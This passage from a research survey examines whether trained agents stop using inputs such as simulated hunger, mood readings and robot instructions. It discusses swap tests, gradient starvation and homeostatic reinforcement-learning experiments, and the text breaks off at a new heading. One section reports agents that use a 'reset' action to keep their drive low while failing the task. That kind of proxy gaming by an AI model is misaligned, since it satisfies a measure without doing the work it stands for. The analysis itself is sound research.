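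There is reason to doubt that deep networks recover this way. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises earlier work in which deeper non-linear networks were more biased towards shortcuts. That work also showed theoretically that the bias is unavoidable in networks with a common non-linear unit, the ReLU, but absent in linear models. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) found that early training can permanently determine how a network combines two sources, even when they are equally informative, and warns that conclusions from wide, shallow networks do not transfer to deep ones.

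Unlike the linear model at k = 1, deep networks do not rely equally on equal inputs. When *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) fed networks two copies of the same input, many came to depend on one copy and neglect the other. The order of training also matters. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), the longer a model trained on text alone before images were added, the less it later attended to them. A forager that is already competent may likewise neglect an energy reading added later, though none of these experiments used a motive variable.

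### Simple cues and the data needed to outweigh them

*Sometimes less is more* (2026) separates two properties that the linear example mixes. A feature's predictivity is the fraction of examples in which it gives the right answer, and its availability is how easily a network can extract and use it. Networks often rely on an available feature instead of a more predictive one, a tendency known as simplicity bias.

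This bias could push a drive-based agent towards using its motive or towards ignoring it. The motive may be easier to use because the agent receives its energy level directly as a number, whereas a visual cue may need several layers of processing. But the motive alone seldom determines the right action. Suppose the bush is sometimes to the left of the pool and sometimes to the right. The forager should go left if it is hungry and the bush is on the left, or if it is thirsty and the bush is on the right. Neither its need nor the layout predicts the direction by itself. This is a two-bit parity problem, and *Sometimes less is more* measures how hard a feature is to learn by the number of bits in such problems. A worn path that usually leads the right way needs only one bit, so by this measure it is easier to learn.

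*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) measures difficulty by the smallest number of examples a network needs to learn a feature from a random start. It then assumes, as *APT* does, that among solutions with similar reward, training tends towards features that are easier to acquire. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to work out when that preference should end. They treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training data:

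$$\text{total cost}=L(p)+N\cdot D(p)$$

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model p, N is the number of examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed per example because the model's predictions are imperfect. Scarce data favour a simple model, but with enough examples, a more complex model's better predictions save more bits than its longer description adds.

Combining this with the information bound gives an estimate for an imitating forager. If using the motive perfectly requires ΔL extra bits of description, the motive-blind policy stays cheaper until

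$$N=\frac{\Delta L}{I(a;m\mid o)}\ge\frac{\Delta L}{H(m\mid o)}$$

If ΔL is 1,000 bits and the surroundings predict the motive 95% of the time, it takes at least about 3,500 examples before training favours the policy that uses the motive. At 99%, it takes more than 12,000. If the surroundings determine the motive exactly, training never favours that policy, however many examples there are.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on networks trained to sort images of handwritten digits into smaller or larger than 5. Colour gave an easy but unreliable hint, and a watermark gave a strong hint that required memorising many patterns. As the data grew, the networks switched between features in the order the theory predicted. They first gave up colour for the digit's shape, the reliable feature, but more data could also do harm by making them switch to watermarks where those predicted the label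 better than shape did. A forager with an exact energy reading has no such incentive to switch, but one with a noisy reading might, because other inputs could then improve on the reading. The theory also assumes a fixed source of examples, whereas a forager's own behaviour changes what it sees.

### How reliance can stall or fall

The linear model recovers because the cue's mistakes keep producing errors, which training then corrects. Several mechanisms can weaken this correction, and some can make a policy rely less on the motive even after it has learned to use it.

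The gradient of cross-entropy, the usual loss for choosing among categories, fades as the network becomes confident in the right answer. An example that the network already classifies confidently using one feature therefore contributes little to learning another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. Under squared error, by contrast, a correctly classified example still produces a correction until the output reaches its target.

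*Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines feature i as starving feature j if making i stronger lowers the network's final response to j. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified network with two coupled features of unequal strength, trained with cross-entropy and weight decay. It also reports an experiment in which a small network learned to separate two curved clusters of points. When a slight shift made a straight boundary enough to separate them, the network learned one direction and neglected the other. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the neglected direction.

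Exceptions limit starvation. If the cue misleads the forager 5% of the time, cross-entropy produces a large correction in exactly those cases. Training on reward is less forgiving. Let p be the probability of the right action and Δr the reward it gains over the wrong one. Imitation with cross-entropy pushes the gap between the two action scores by 1−p, whereas the gradient of expected reward pushes it by

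$$p(1-p)\,\Delta r$$

When a cue makes the forager confidently wrong, so that it takes the right action with probability p = 0.01, the push towards that action is 0.99 under cross-entropy but only about 0.01 under reward with Δr = 1. The forager rarely tries the right action, so it rarely learns that the action is better. A motive-blind policy can therefore persist for a long time even though its mistakes reduce its reward. This calculation suggests that results from imitation learning may underestimate the problem in drive-based agents, although rewarding random behaviour would help by keeping p away from zero.

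Designers often add weight decay, a small penalty on the squared weights. In the linear example with a perfect cue, suppose the forager starts out relying wholly on its motive, with w = 1 and v = 0. It makes no errors, so training on squared error alone would leave it there. But its squared weights sum to 1, while those of the mixture w = 0.1 and v = 0.3, which gives the same outputs, have a sum of only 0.1. A light penalty therefore slowly moves the network to the mixture, where it relies much less on its motive and performs almost as well.

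With the 95% cue, the penalty can make the cue's early lead over the motive permanent. Adding λ/2 times the squared weights to half the mean squared error gives final contributions of 0.95 from the motive and 0.04 from the cue at λ = 0.01. At λ = 1 they are 0.21 and 0.64, so the cue contributes more than the motive however long training lasts.

The effect runs the other way if the motive route needs the smaller weights. In the clearest published case of reliance that rises and then fades, the route that fades is the one that needs smaller weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on sequences of labelled handwritten characters followed by one without a label. The network could copy the label of a matching character in the sequence or, because the pairings never changed, memorise each character's label.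 To test which it did, they randomly relabelled the characters so that only copying would work.

Copying appeared, peaked and then disappeared while the training loss kept falling. An earlier experiment with the same settings had stopped before the peak, so it did not show the decline. A penalty on squared weights reduced the decline and may have eliminated it. One explanation is that copying needs one general mechanism, whereas memorising needs weights for every character.

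Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, tracked the change in a two-layer network. Their test exchanged the labels of the two characters in the sequence, much as a swap test exchanges values of a motive. The network followed the exchanged labels early in training and the memorised ones later. It still used the sequence, since its final strategy needed the correct label to appear somewhere in it. Copying persisted when the unlabelled image exactly matched one in the sequence.

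*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives conditions for this rise and fall from a model that selects between a copying predictor and a memorising one. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) reports a similar shift in language models. To identify a word's part of speech, they relied at first on its position and later on the word itself, and the shift came sooner for common words.

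A forager that settles into a fixed circuit of bushes and pools would follow the same pattern. The analogy holds only if the field stays fixed, as the characters' labels did, and it is limited because the label experiments involve no needs or rewards.

A network with memory can reconstruct the motive, for example by counting steps and meals to estimate its energy. Early in training this estimate is poor, so the energy reading is worth using. As the estimate improves, H(m|o) shrinks, and the penalty for ignoring the reading shrinks with it. Here o includes everything in memory.

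A small penalty does not by itself make the network switch from the reading to its memory estimate. If the reading is exact and the policy already uses it well, there is no error to correct, but noise in the reading introduces one. Suppose the reading has a typical error of 5 units and the memory estimate has an independent error of 20. The most accurate weighted average of the two gives the reading a weight of 0.94. If the agent gets better at tracking its need during training and the memory error drops to 1 unit, that weight falls to 0.04.

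**Successful regulation.** A forager that manages its energy well is rarely hungry. Suppose its energy is at first equally likely to be in any of ten bands, which is 3.3 bits of uncertainty. If good habits then keep it in one band 95% of the time and spread the rest evenly over the other nine, the uncertainty drops to 0.44 bits. The energy reading can then add at most 0.44 bits of information on average, whatever else the policy observes.

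Smaller deviations from the set point also weaken the learning signal. Suppose the ideal response equals the deviation, so the correct weight on it is 1. Under squared error, the gradient on this weight is proportional to the average squared deviation, so deviations ten times smaller make the gradient a hundred times smaller. With weight decay of 0.01, the final weight is 0.99 when deviations typically measure 1 unit and 0.5 when they measure 0.1.

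This effect can correct itself. If the policy relies on the energy reading to keep energy stable, a weaker response lets energy drift, and the larger deviations restore the learning signal. Regulation leads to lasting bypass only if something else, such as a memorised circuit or a learned proxy, keeps energy stable instead.

### When an agent must tell its internal states apart

Two theoretical papers from 2026 establish limits on what a capable agent can ignore. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) considers yes-or-no predictions about what follows a given sequence of actions. Suppose the forager sees the same bush and pool twice, once with plenty of energy and once nearly exhausted. Each time, it has to predict whether it could still move after walking to the pool. The chance that it could is 90% the first time and 10% the second.

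An agent that treats the two occasions alike must answer yes with the same probability q on both. It is wrong with probability 1−q on the first and q on the second, and these add up to 1 whatever q is. It cannot do well on both. If μ is the distance of each chance from 50%, here 0.4, and a fraction f of the test cases are pairs of this type that the agent's memory fails to separate, its average shortfall relative to the best possible score is at least

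$$f\cdot\frac{2\mu}{1+2\mu}$$

For μ = 0.4 and f = 10%, the shortfall is at least 4.4%. An agent with a smaller shortfall must separate some of these pairs.

Nayebi extends the argument to hidden conditions that reverse the best answer. He compares the internal variables that track these conditions to the homeostatic and emotional signals studied in neuroscience. The result applies only to distinctions that the tests cover. If an agent never encounters the same view under opposite needs, it can merge hunger and thirst into one internal state without performing worse.

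Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a version for decisions over many steps. Two hidden conditions lead the agent to the same place, but the good actions there have no overlap. Suppose any sufficiently good agent reaches that place with probability at least ρ, no later than step T, and a wrong action there costs at least G in future reward. An agent whose total is within

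$$\tfrac12\,\rho\,\gamma^{T}G$$

of the best in both conditions must have different memory contents in the two. With ρ = 0.8, T = 50, γ = 0.99 and G = 10, the threshold is 2.4. A motive-blind forager that does better than this in both conditions must be tracking its need by some other means.

This fits the reward bound, because both results depend on how often the same observation calls for different actions depending on the need. A policy that ignores the motive can score well if such cases are rare or the wrong action loses little reward. But a policy with no information about the need cannot perform well when these cases are common and mistakes lose a lot of reward. Decorrelation, a training remedy, deliberately creates such cases.

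Neither theorem requires the information to come from the motive variable. Yamin and colleagues illustrate this with ForkWorld, a corridor that ends in a fork. In half the cases, the controls for up and down are swapped, and nothing in the agent's input reveals which case applies. An agent without memory reached the goal 19% of the time, worse than the 50% it could get by always committing to one branch. Agents with memory reached it 75% to 88% of the time, mostly by trying a branch and seeing which way they moved. These agents built an internal representation of which controls were in force, although no input supplied it. A simple classifier could not identify the controls from the agents' internal activity on the first visit to the fork, but it identified them 97% to 100% of the time on later visits.

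A forager can calculate its hunger exactly by counting steps and meals, if each changes its energy by a fixed amount and the starting level is known. A policy that calculates hunger this way can then match one that reads its hunger signal in every situation that arises in training, so reward alone cannot favour reading the signal. Starting each episode at a random energy level gives the policy that reads the signal an advantage, at least until something later in the episode reveals the starting level.

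## Experiments on agents with simulated needs and moods

Only some trained agents act on the readings they receive of their simulated needs and moods. The clearest evidence comes from a game-playing agent with an adjustable mood. Its designers changed the mood after training and compared the agent's actions. A quarter of the networks with the simplest design ignored the mood almost completely. The evidence for hunger-like needs is less direct. Researchers have mostly removed an input before training or disturbed a need while training continued, and neither procedure isolates how a trained policy uses its reading of the need.

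### Agents trained with an input missing

*EVAAA*, the test bed with four internal variables, places agents in a 3D world and bases their reward on changes in those variables. Agents practise in increasingly difficult worlds and then face unfamiliar test scenes. The benchmark covers three learning algorithms: DQN, which learns the value of each action; PPO, which adjusts action probabilities directly; and DreamerV3, which also learns a model of the world and practises inside it. Human players did far better than all three on the unfamiliar scenes.

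One experiment withheld one type of input at a time. Agents without the four internal readings failed to learn to survive, and so did agents without vision. Because the reported effect is on learning, the experiment is best treated as a retraining test. It does not show whether the trained policy acts on the readings.

The readings could help an agent learn even if a good policy doesn't need them to choose actions. PPO trains an estimate of expected reward alongside the policy and judges each action by whether the outcome beats that estimate. If the reward depends on hunger but the estimate has no access to hunger, the estimate is poor and the learning signal is noisy, so the agent might fail to learn. Giving the readings to the reward estimate but not to the policy would separate this effect from any help they give in choosing actions.

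Another test scene offers a choice between two resources, which could come close to a swap test. If the tester keeps the scene the same but reverses which need is more urgent at the start, a policy that uses its readings should reverse its choice. The success rate alone is less informative, because an agent that always walks to the food is right half the time if half the trials begin with hunger, and an agent with enough time can visit both resources in any order. Training in harder worlds did not reliably improve performance on this choice.

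In a much simpler environment, an agent's survival is itself some evidence of whether it relies on its internal signals. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, Yoshida (2025) gave an agent three levers, only one of which supplies food at any time. The correct lever gives food 90% of the time, and the food moves with probability 0.01 per step. The agent's energy falls by 0.05 per step and rises by 0.12 with each meal, and the agent dies if it reaches 1 or −1. Its only inputs are its energy and its last action, and a recurrent layer gives it memory.

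An agent that ignored its energy reading could not find out where the food was. Over a long run it would choose the right lever at most a third of the time and eat on at most 30% of steps, but it needs to eat on about 42% to maintain its energy. An agent that keeps finding the food after the food moves, as Yoshida's does, must therefore be using its energy reading.

Yoshida mainly compared agents trained with and without their last action as an input, and did not test the energy input directly. Agents that received only their energy generally died early, though they survived when the food happened to stay at one lever. They could tell from a rise in energy that a lever had given food, but not which lever they had chosen. Agents that also received their last action survived longer, and those given the last four energy readings did better than those given only the latest.

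That last result leaves it unclear what "using energy" means here. Energy rises by 0.07 after a meal and falls by 0.05 otherwise, so the *change* between two readings shows whether the last choice produced food, while the *level* shows how urgently the agent needs it. An agent could rely heavily on the change and little on the level, using energy more to detect food than to track hunger. The level probably matters too, because an agent that kept choosing the right lever would overshoot the upper limit within about 17 steps. A tester could check by adding 0.3 to every reading in the agent's recent history, which leaves the changes intact, and seeing whether the agent rests more.

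This is good evidence that an agent used a hunger-like reading, but only because its world had almost nothing else in it. A forager with a camera has other ways to find food, so its survival would not be good evidence that it used such a reading.

### Disturbing one need while learning continues

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, changed a need partway through training. Their agents move around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place, and have a separate need for each resource. All four needs start at 0.5, have a set point of 5 and fall by 0.004 per step. One type of agent uses a single network trained on the combined drive. The other has four smaller networks, each rewarded for one need, and takes the action with the highest total score across them. Every network receives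 all four need readings, and the two designs have about the same number of weights.

The experimenters held the fourth need at 20 for the second half of a 30,000-step run. The single-network agents then regulated their other three needs poorly and did not clearly recover, while the modular agents were almost unaffected. These results are averages over 50 agents of each type.

The result suggests that the single network's actions depended on the fourth reading, while the modular agent's either did not or did so only where appropriate. The intervention resembles a swap test, but the new value was far outside anything the networks had encountered. A network may respond very differently to an extreme input than to an ordinary change in need.

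The reward changed as well, while the agents were still learning. Dulberg and colleagues note that the fixed need no longer produces any reward of its own. Their formula for the combined drive implies a larger side effect:

$$D(H)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{4}|h_i^*-h_i|^4}$$

If one need is 2 units from its set point and the others are at theirs, correcting it lowers the drive from 4 to 0, for a reward of 4. If the fourth need is then fixed at 20, which is 15 units from its set point, the same correction lowers the drive from 225.036 to 225, for a reward of about 0.036. By this formula, the single network lost about 99% of its reward for meeting that need. In the modular agent, each network's reward depends only on its own need, so the same correction still gives a reward of 4.

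The single network's trouble could therefore come from the unfamiliar input, the weakened reward or both. Freezing the weights before changing the reading would rule out the weakened reward as a cause. Using a value the agent had seen before, such as 3 or 6, would make the intervention a proper swap test.

The modular agent's stability is also ambiguous. The networks for the other three needs should ignore the fourth reading, because it does not affect their rewards. But the fourth network should respond to a large surplus by steering the agent away from its resource. If it did not, the agent was stable partly because it ignored a reading it should have used. Comparing how often the agents visited the fourth resource before and after the change would help to settle this.

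### A satisfied drive beside a failed task

An agent can keep its drive low and still fail at everything the drive was meant to encourage. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents with PPO in DoorKey, a small grid game in which the agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. The agent has three needs, which it relieves by seeing new views, picking things up and opening or closing the door. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount per step, up to a maximum of 1. The drive is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 0.75. The reward is the score for reaching the goal plus the fall in drive, and the policy receives all three needs as inputs.

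In some runs, Metoyer gave the agent an extra action that set all three needs to zero and did nothing else. With this action, the agent learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second game, KeyCorridor, it learned the task in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

The table gives the DoorKey results for two growth rates, with and without a common technique that rescales the learning signal in each batch. The reset share is the fraction of steps on which the agent used the reset action. The last two columns are medians across runs.

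| Growth per step | Rescaling | Solved without reset | Solved with reset | Reset share | Average drive with reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | on | 20/20 | 1/20 | 0.061 | 0.035 |
| 1/160 | off | 20/20 | 0/20 | 0.096 | 0.018 |
| 1/40 | on | 11/20 | 1/20 | 0.270 | 0.023 |
| 1/40 | off | 20/20 | 0/20 | 0.189 | 0.043 |

By design, a low drive should mean that the agent has explored, picked up the key and opened the door. The agents with the reset action had a low drive, but they opened the door in only 14% to 17% of episodes. They picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes, and their episodes usually ran close to the 640-step limit.

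The reward did not favour this outcome. Because drive reductions telescope, an agent can earn at most 0.75 from relief in an episode, however often it resets. Metoyer searched for good solutions to 200 layouts and, for each layout, found one worth at least 1.46, about twice what the trained agents earned. In the best solutions, the agent used the reset once or twice and then went to the goal. The trained policies stayed close to random, scoring between 1.84 and 1.94 on a scale where choosing evenly among the seven actions scores 1.95. In most of these runs, PPO seems never to have learned the task, rather than having learned it and then abandoned it.

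None of this measures how much a policy relies on the needs, because a policy that ignores them can keep the drive just as low. Suppose an agent uses the reset with probability 0.1 on every step, regardless of its needs. At a growth rate of 1/160, and ignoring other relief, its drive averages about 0.03 over a 640-step episode, which is within the range Metoyer observed.

Agents used the reset on 6% to 10% of steps when needs grew slowly and on 19% to 27% when they grew quickly, which looks like a response to need. But Metoyer trained separate agents for each growth rate, so each agent could have learned a fixed reset rate that suited the growth rate it was trained on. A swap test would hold the agent's view fixed, set all three needs first to 0 and then to 1, and compare the probability of the reset action. Metoyer's main comparisons don't include such a test.

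Penalizing each reset changed what the agents learned. At the slower growth rate with rescaling on, a penalty of 0.01 raised the number of successful runs only from 1 to 3 out of 20, but a penalty of 0.1 raised it to all 20. Because the penalty acted through training, its effect doesn't show whether the trained agents rely on their simulated needs or moods either.

Two further results, from agents without the reset action, give some reason to suspect that the agents relied little on their needs. Metoyer expected growing needs to create urgency and speed up learning, but agents with growing needs first solved the task after a median of about 312,000 steps, compared with about 283,000 for agents whose needs could only fall. Successful episodes took around 20 steps in both cases. Metoyer concludes that the benefit came from one-off rewards for reaching subgoals. A policy can earn those rewards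 without reading its needs, since picking up the key is a good first move at any need level.

In the other result, needs grew by 1/20 per step, and most agents picked up and dropped the key over and over. This kept the need to pick things up between 0.10 and 0.33 on average, while the other two needs stayed near their maximum. Satisfying a need at its maximum gives the most relief, so an agent guided by its need readings might be expected to turn to the two neglected needs. The agents' failure to do so does not establish bypass, because they may never have learned how to reach and open the door. Changing a trained agent's need readings would show whether the key-dropping depends on them.

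### Changing the mood of a finished agent

In *Mood Manifolds*, Fumarola and Ruan tested reliance much more directly. Their agent plays Pac-Mind++, a maze game with pellets to collect and ghosts to avoid. Its mood consists of three numbers: a weight on reward, a weight on the penalty for hazards, and a temperature that controls how random its actions are. During training, a new mood is drawn at the start of each episode and determines how the agent is scored, so the same route can score well in one mood and badly in another.

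After training, Fumarola and Ruan froze the weights, gave the network the same stored observations under different moods, and compared the action probabilities. They counted a network as collapsed if the average difference between moods was below 0.02, on a measure where 0 means identical probabilities. They trained each design 12 times from different random starts.

Three of the 12 networks collapsed when the mood was just another input. One of 12 collapsed with feature modulation, in which the mood rescales activity inside the network. None collapsed in the full design, which adds separate predictions of reward and cost, a fixed rule linking mood to temperature, and a training term that rewards different actions in different moods. That last term directly penalises collapse, which partly explains why none occurred.

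Twelve runs are too few to rank the designs with any confidence. With 3 collapses in 12 runs, the 95% interval for the true collapse rate is about 5% to 57%, and a difference as large as 3 against 0 would arise fairly often by chance. The finding that three networks collapsed is more secure. They received the mood on every step and their reward depended on it, yet they acted almost the same whatever it was. The cut-off also counts only networks that ignored the mood almost entirely, and Fumarola and Ruan report that several networks with the simple design ignored *parts* of it.

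The collapse is surprising, because the usual explanation for bypass does not seem to apply. The mood was chosen independently of the maze during training, so the agent could not infer it from its surroundings. Perhaps, for much of training, adapting to the mood earned the networks so little reward that they could ignore it. In the full design, agents scored 167 points per episode with a 5.8% collision rate in a reward-seeking mood, and 132 points with a 0.9% collision rate in a cautious mood. A collision subtracts 1 point, or 2 in the cautious mood. Avoiding an extra 0.05 collisions per episode is therefore worth about 0.1 points in that mood, far less than the 35 points given up. Most of the incentive for caution would have to come from a separate penalty for being near a ghost, which is at most 0.05 points per step.

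One collapsed network remained after the designers added the fixed temperature rule. Its scores may have grown large enough to cancel the rule's effect, or it may have scored all its actions about equally, in which case changing the temperature has little effect. The published results do not show which happened.

Changing the mood affects behavior in networks that use it. Fumarola and Ruan built an alarm that switches the full design from a reward-seeking to a cautious mood when danger seems high. The switch reduced the chance of a collision after the alarm from 6.1% to 1.7% without changing the weights. They also trained a version in which the mood adjusted the training loss but was not an input to the policy. As expected, changing that agent's mood after training had no effect.

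Bypass could be more common with hunger than with this mood. A hungry forager can do without its energy reading by counting meals or by following a routine that keeps its energy stable. Neither alternative is available for this mood, which stays fixed throughout an episode regardless of what the agent does. The collapse rate therefore does not carry over to drive-based agents, but the collapses show that bypass can happen without either alternative.

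The tests covered only finished networks, so they do not show whether the three collapsed ones ever used the mood. None of the experiments described here appears to have tracked reliance during training.

### Emotion states in language-model agents

Designers of language-model agents usually write the emotion into the prompt of a model that someone else has already trained. The emotion's effect on behaviour then depends on how the model responds to that text, and no further training strengthens or weakens the link.

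Vekić and colleagues fitted potted plants with sensors for light, temperature and soil moisture, and used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to generate what the plants say. Each plant's emotional state consists of three numbers, for pleasure, arousal and dominance. The program puts the state into the prompt, the model writes a reply, and in most versions a classifier updates the state based on that reply. The team compared six versions of the agent, from one with no emotion processing to one with emotional memory, across 3,443 replies. All six received the same recorded sensor data from a good day and a bad day.

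The plants' internal states only partly matched the emotional tone of their replies. Even a close match would have been weak evidence that the states influenced the replies, because the replies help set the states. For example, a plant in dry soil might complain even if the emotion in its prompt has no effect on its model. The classifier detects sadness in the complaint, and the plant's pleasure score drops. The soil is still dry at the next step, so the plant complains again. The log then shows low pleasure followed by a complaint, although the pleasure score did not influence what the plant wrote.

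The team also tried presenting the emotion either as numbers or as a verbal description, and found no significant difference in the tone of the replies. This could mean that the model used both forms equally well or that it ignored both. The comparison between the six versions is an ablation, which adds or removes whole components. It shows how the architecture affects the agents' emotional trajectories, but adding a component changes the prompt and the processing steps as well as the emotion.

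Other builders have released similar systems with less testing. The post *i built an opus agent with simulated interoception repo link* offers code that gives a language model a simulated body, with internal states based on neuroscience papers. It warns users that the agent will behave differently from what they are used to. The release includes no evaluation tools. The system also changes the agent's memory and adds other language-model agents as companions, so unusual behaviour would not by itself show that the simulated body caused it.

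A swap test would be easy to run on both systems. The tester would keep the sensor message and the conversation history fixed, replace "distressed" with "content" in the prompt, and sample many replies to each version. The history has to stay the same because earlier complaints in it can reveal the mood even after the label changes. If the replies still sounded distressed under the new label, the tester could repeat the swap with a neutral history to find out whether the old complaints were responsible.

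## Experiments on agents that are given instructions or target scores

Some robots receive a written instruction, and some game-playing agents receive a target score. Both are inputs that the designers chose, and a trained network may learn to ignore them, as it may ignore a hunger signal. Researchers have tested instructions and target scores far more often than drives, so these experiments provide the best available evidence on when a policy stops using an input.

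Instructions are only partly comparable to drives. An instruction such as "put the bowl in the drawer" usually stays the same for a whole episode, whereas hunger rises and falls. Ignoring the instruction also does not harm the robot's body. Most of these policies learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, so they never experience the consequences of a wrong choice during training.

### A robot trained without its instructions

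A vision-language-action model is first trained on images and text, then on robot demonstrations to turn a camera image and an instruction into movements. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a version of one such model, QwenGR00T, on images alone and compared it with the ordinary version.

On 24 simulated kitchen tasks, the image-only policy succeeded 44.6% of the time and the ordinary policy 47.8%. With 50 trials per task, chance alone could produce this gap. The image-only policy probably did about as well because operators usually record the same task many times in the same place, so the policy can infer the task from the scene.

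The averages hide large differences between tasks. The image-only policy moved an object from a plate to a bowl in 26% of trials, compared with 60% for the ordinary policy, but it put a bottle in a cabinet in 70% of trials, compared with 46%. Instructions seem to have helped with some tasks but not others.

Lian and colleagues ran the same comparison on LIBERO, a benchmark with four groups of tasks. In three groups, each scene has only one task. In the fourth, Goal, several tasks use the same bowls, stove and drawer.

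| LIBERO group | Image only | Image and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

Goal has ten tasks, so 9.8% is about what a policy would score by picking a task at random. Nothing in the scene reveals the task, so a policy that scores 97.4%, as in the other column, must be using its instruction.

The last comparison used varied recordings of real robots. The image-only policy reached a training loss of 0.13, against 0.08 for the ordinary one. Lian and colleagues call these losses comparable, although the image-only policy's is over 60% higher. In SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks different from the recordings, the image-only policy succeeded almost 0% of the time, against 55.2% for the ordinary policy. Work cited in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) complicates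 this result, because robots in that work often completed the simulator's standard tasks without instructions.

All three comparisons are retraining tests, which show where a policy can succeed without instructions. The information bound explains why such a policy loses little when the scene predicts the task. To show that the ordinary policy ignores its instructions in those scenes, researchers have to change the instruction it receives after training instead.

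### Changing the instruction after training

When *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) replaced an instruction with a meaningless string of letters, the robot still picked up the salad dressing and put it in the basket, along nearly the same path. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that rewording instructions barely affected the success of another model, OpenVLA-OFT. The paper considers three explanations: the model may understand the new wording, match a few keywords, or ignore language altogether. Rewording cannot easily distinguish a model that understands the instruction from one that ignores it, because both should act as before.

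A swap test avoids this problem by changing the instruction so that it calls for a different action in the same scene. *LangGap* (2026) used this kind of test on π0.5, a robot model that scores over 95% on LIBERO. Its success fell to 29.3% when the instruction named a different object and to 0% when it named a different destination. In some of these failures, the robot may have responded to the new instruction but been unable to carry it out. Recording which task the robot attempted would separate these cases from those where it ignored the change.

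Policies were more sensitive to language in other tests. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), random sentences lowered the success of all four policies tested. For two of them, replacing the nouns did the most damage on LIBERO's Goal tasks, where the scene alone doesn't determine what to do. But a random sentence is also an unfamiliar input, so it could disrupt a policy that hadn't used the original sentence's meaning.

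*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested how π0.5 and a second model, GR00T N1.7, respond to several kinds of change in their instructions. Both reacted little to abstract rephrasing or the names of absent objects, but strongly to empty instructions and direction words. How much the models rely on language therefore depends on which part of the instruction changes.

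Whether a policy responds to its instructions also depends on the scene. In *LA4VLA* (2026), a policy given opposite instructions moved in clearly different directions when it was shown the image that belonged with them. When the testers substituted another image, the movements were no longer clearly different. A swap test on a forager could mislead in the same way if it covered only the bushes and pools along the forager's usual route.

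### The LangForce remedy

Lian and colleagues' remedy is to reward the policy in training for actions that the instruction helps to explain. The intended bonus is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{action}\mid\text{image, instruction})}{P(\text{action}\mid\text{image})}=\log\frac{P(\text{instruction}\mid\text{image, action})}{P(\text{instruction}\mid\text{image})}$$

The left side compares the action's probability with and without the instruction. If the instruction raises it from 0.5 to 0.9, the bonus is 0.59. If the image alone makes the action 90% likely and the instruction doesn't change that, the bonus is zero. The right side expresses the same quantity in terms of how much seeing the action helps in guessing the instruction.

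To estimate both probabilities with one network, Lian and colleagues add 64 trainable tokens, which are the only input to the part of the network that generates movements. The network processes its input in order, so the tokens can use only the image if they come before the instruction, but both the image and the instruction if they come after it. Training uses both orders. The loss weights action prediction with the instruction at 0.7, action prediction without it at 0.3, and the bonus at 0.1. The finished robot uses only the order that places the tokens after the instruction.

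| Test | Ordinary policy | With LangForce |
|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv, four tasks | 55.2% | 66.5% |
| Kitchen simulation, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 52.6% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 99.4% |
| Real arm, one block, familiar colours | 21 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Real arm, one block, new colour | 2 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Real arm, four vegetables | 71 of 120 | 97 of 120 |

Success rates rose everywhere, but it is less clear that greater reliance on language was the cause. On the bottle-and-cabinet task, LangForce raised success from 46% to 72%, but the image-only policy reached 70%. The tasks that start from a placemat give better evidence that language helped, since the image-only policy averaged 32.5%, the ordinary one 38.0% and LangForce 48.0%. On the real arm, π0.5 did about as well as LangForce with single blocks, succeeding 25 times out of 30 with familiar colours and 7 out of 30 with the new one.

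It is also uncertain why the method works. Lian and colleagues' bonus measures how much the trainable tokens help predict the instruction. But the tokens are placed before the instruction, so they depend only on the image and cannot contain anything about the instruction that the image lacks. With ideal predictions, the bonus would always be zero, so the formula may not explain the improvement. Something in the method evidently helps, since the full method outperformed two simpler changes. Adding the tokens alone raised SimplerEnv success only to 57.5%, and adding a plain instruction-prediction task to the ordinary policy raised it only to 56.9%.

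As further evidence, Lian and colleagues measured how badly each model predicts the instruction from the image on the Goal tasks. LangForce did worse, at 9.47 nats per token against 8.51 (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and they conclude that it preserves a healthy uncertainty about the task. Both figures are far too high to support that conclusion. Uncertainty among ten equally likely instructions would amount to only 2.3 nats for the whole sentence, so the figures mostly show that neither model predicts these sentences well.

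Park and colleagues later included LangForce in an independent test of five models. They collected failed attempts and reran each one three times from the same starting point: once with a new random seed, once with a sentence of advice on what to do differently, and once with that advice reversed. LangForce recovered 8 of 84 failures with a new seed, 5 with the advice and 1 with the reversed advice. The difference between 5 and 1 is too small to show whether LangForce used the advice. The three general-purpose models recovered 28.2% of failures with a new seed, 12.8% with the advice and 11.8% with the reversed advice.

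Park and colleagues suspect the problem comes from the training data, which pairs each whole episode with a single sentence even though the robot's movements keep changing. The sentence identifies the task, but the robot gets no practice in adjusting its movements to words. When the researchers relabelled the same demonstrations with a description of each segment, the robots moved in the direction specified in a correction in about 84% of episodes, compared with about 53% without relabelling and 50% by chance. Task success did not consistently improve.

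### Policies that receive a target score

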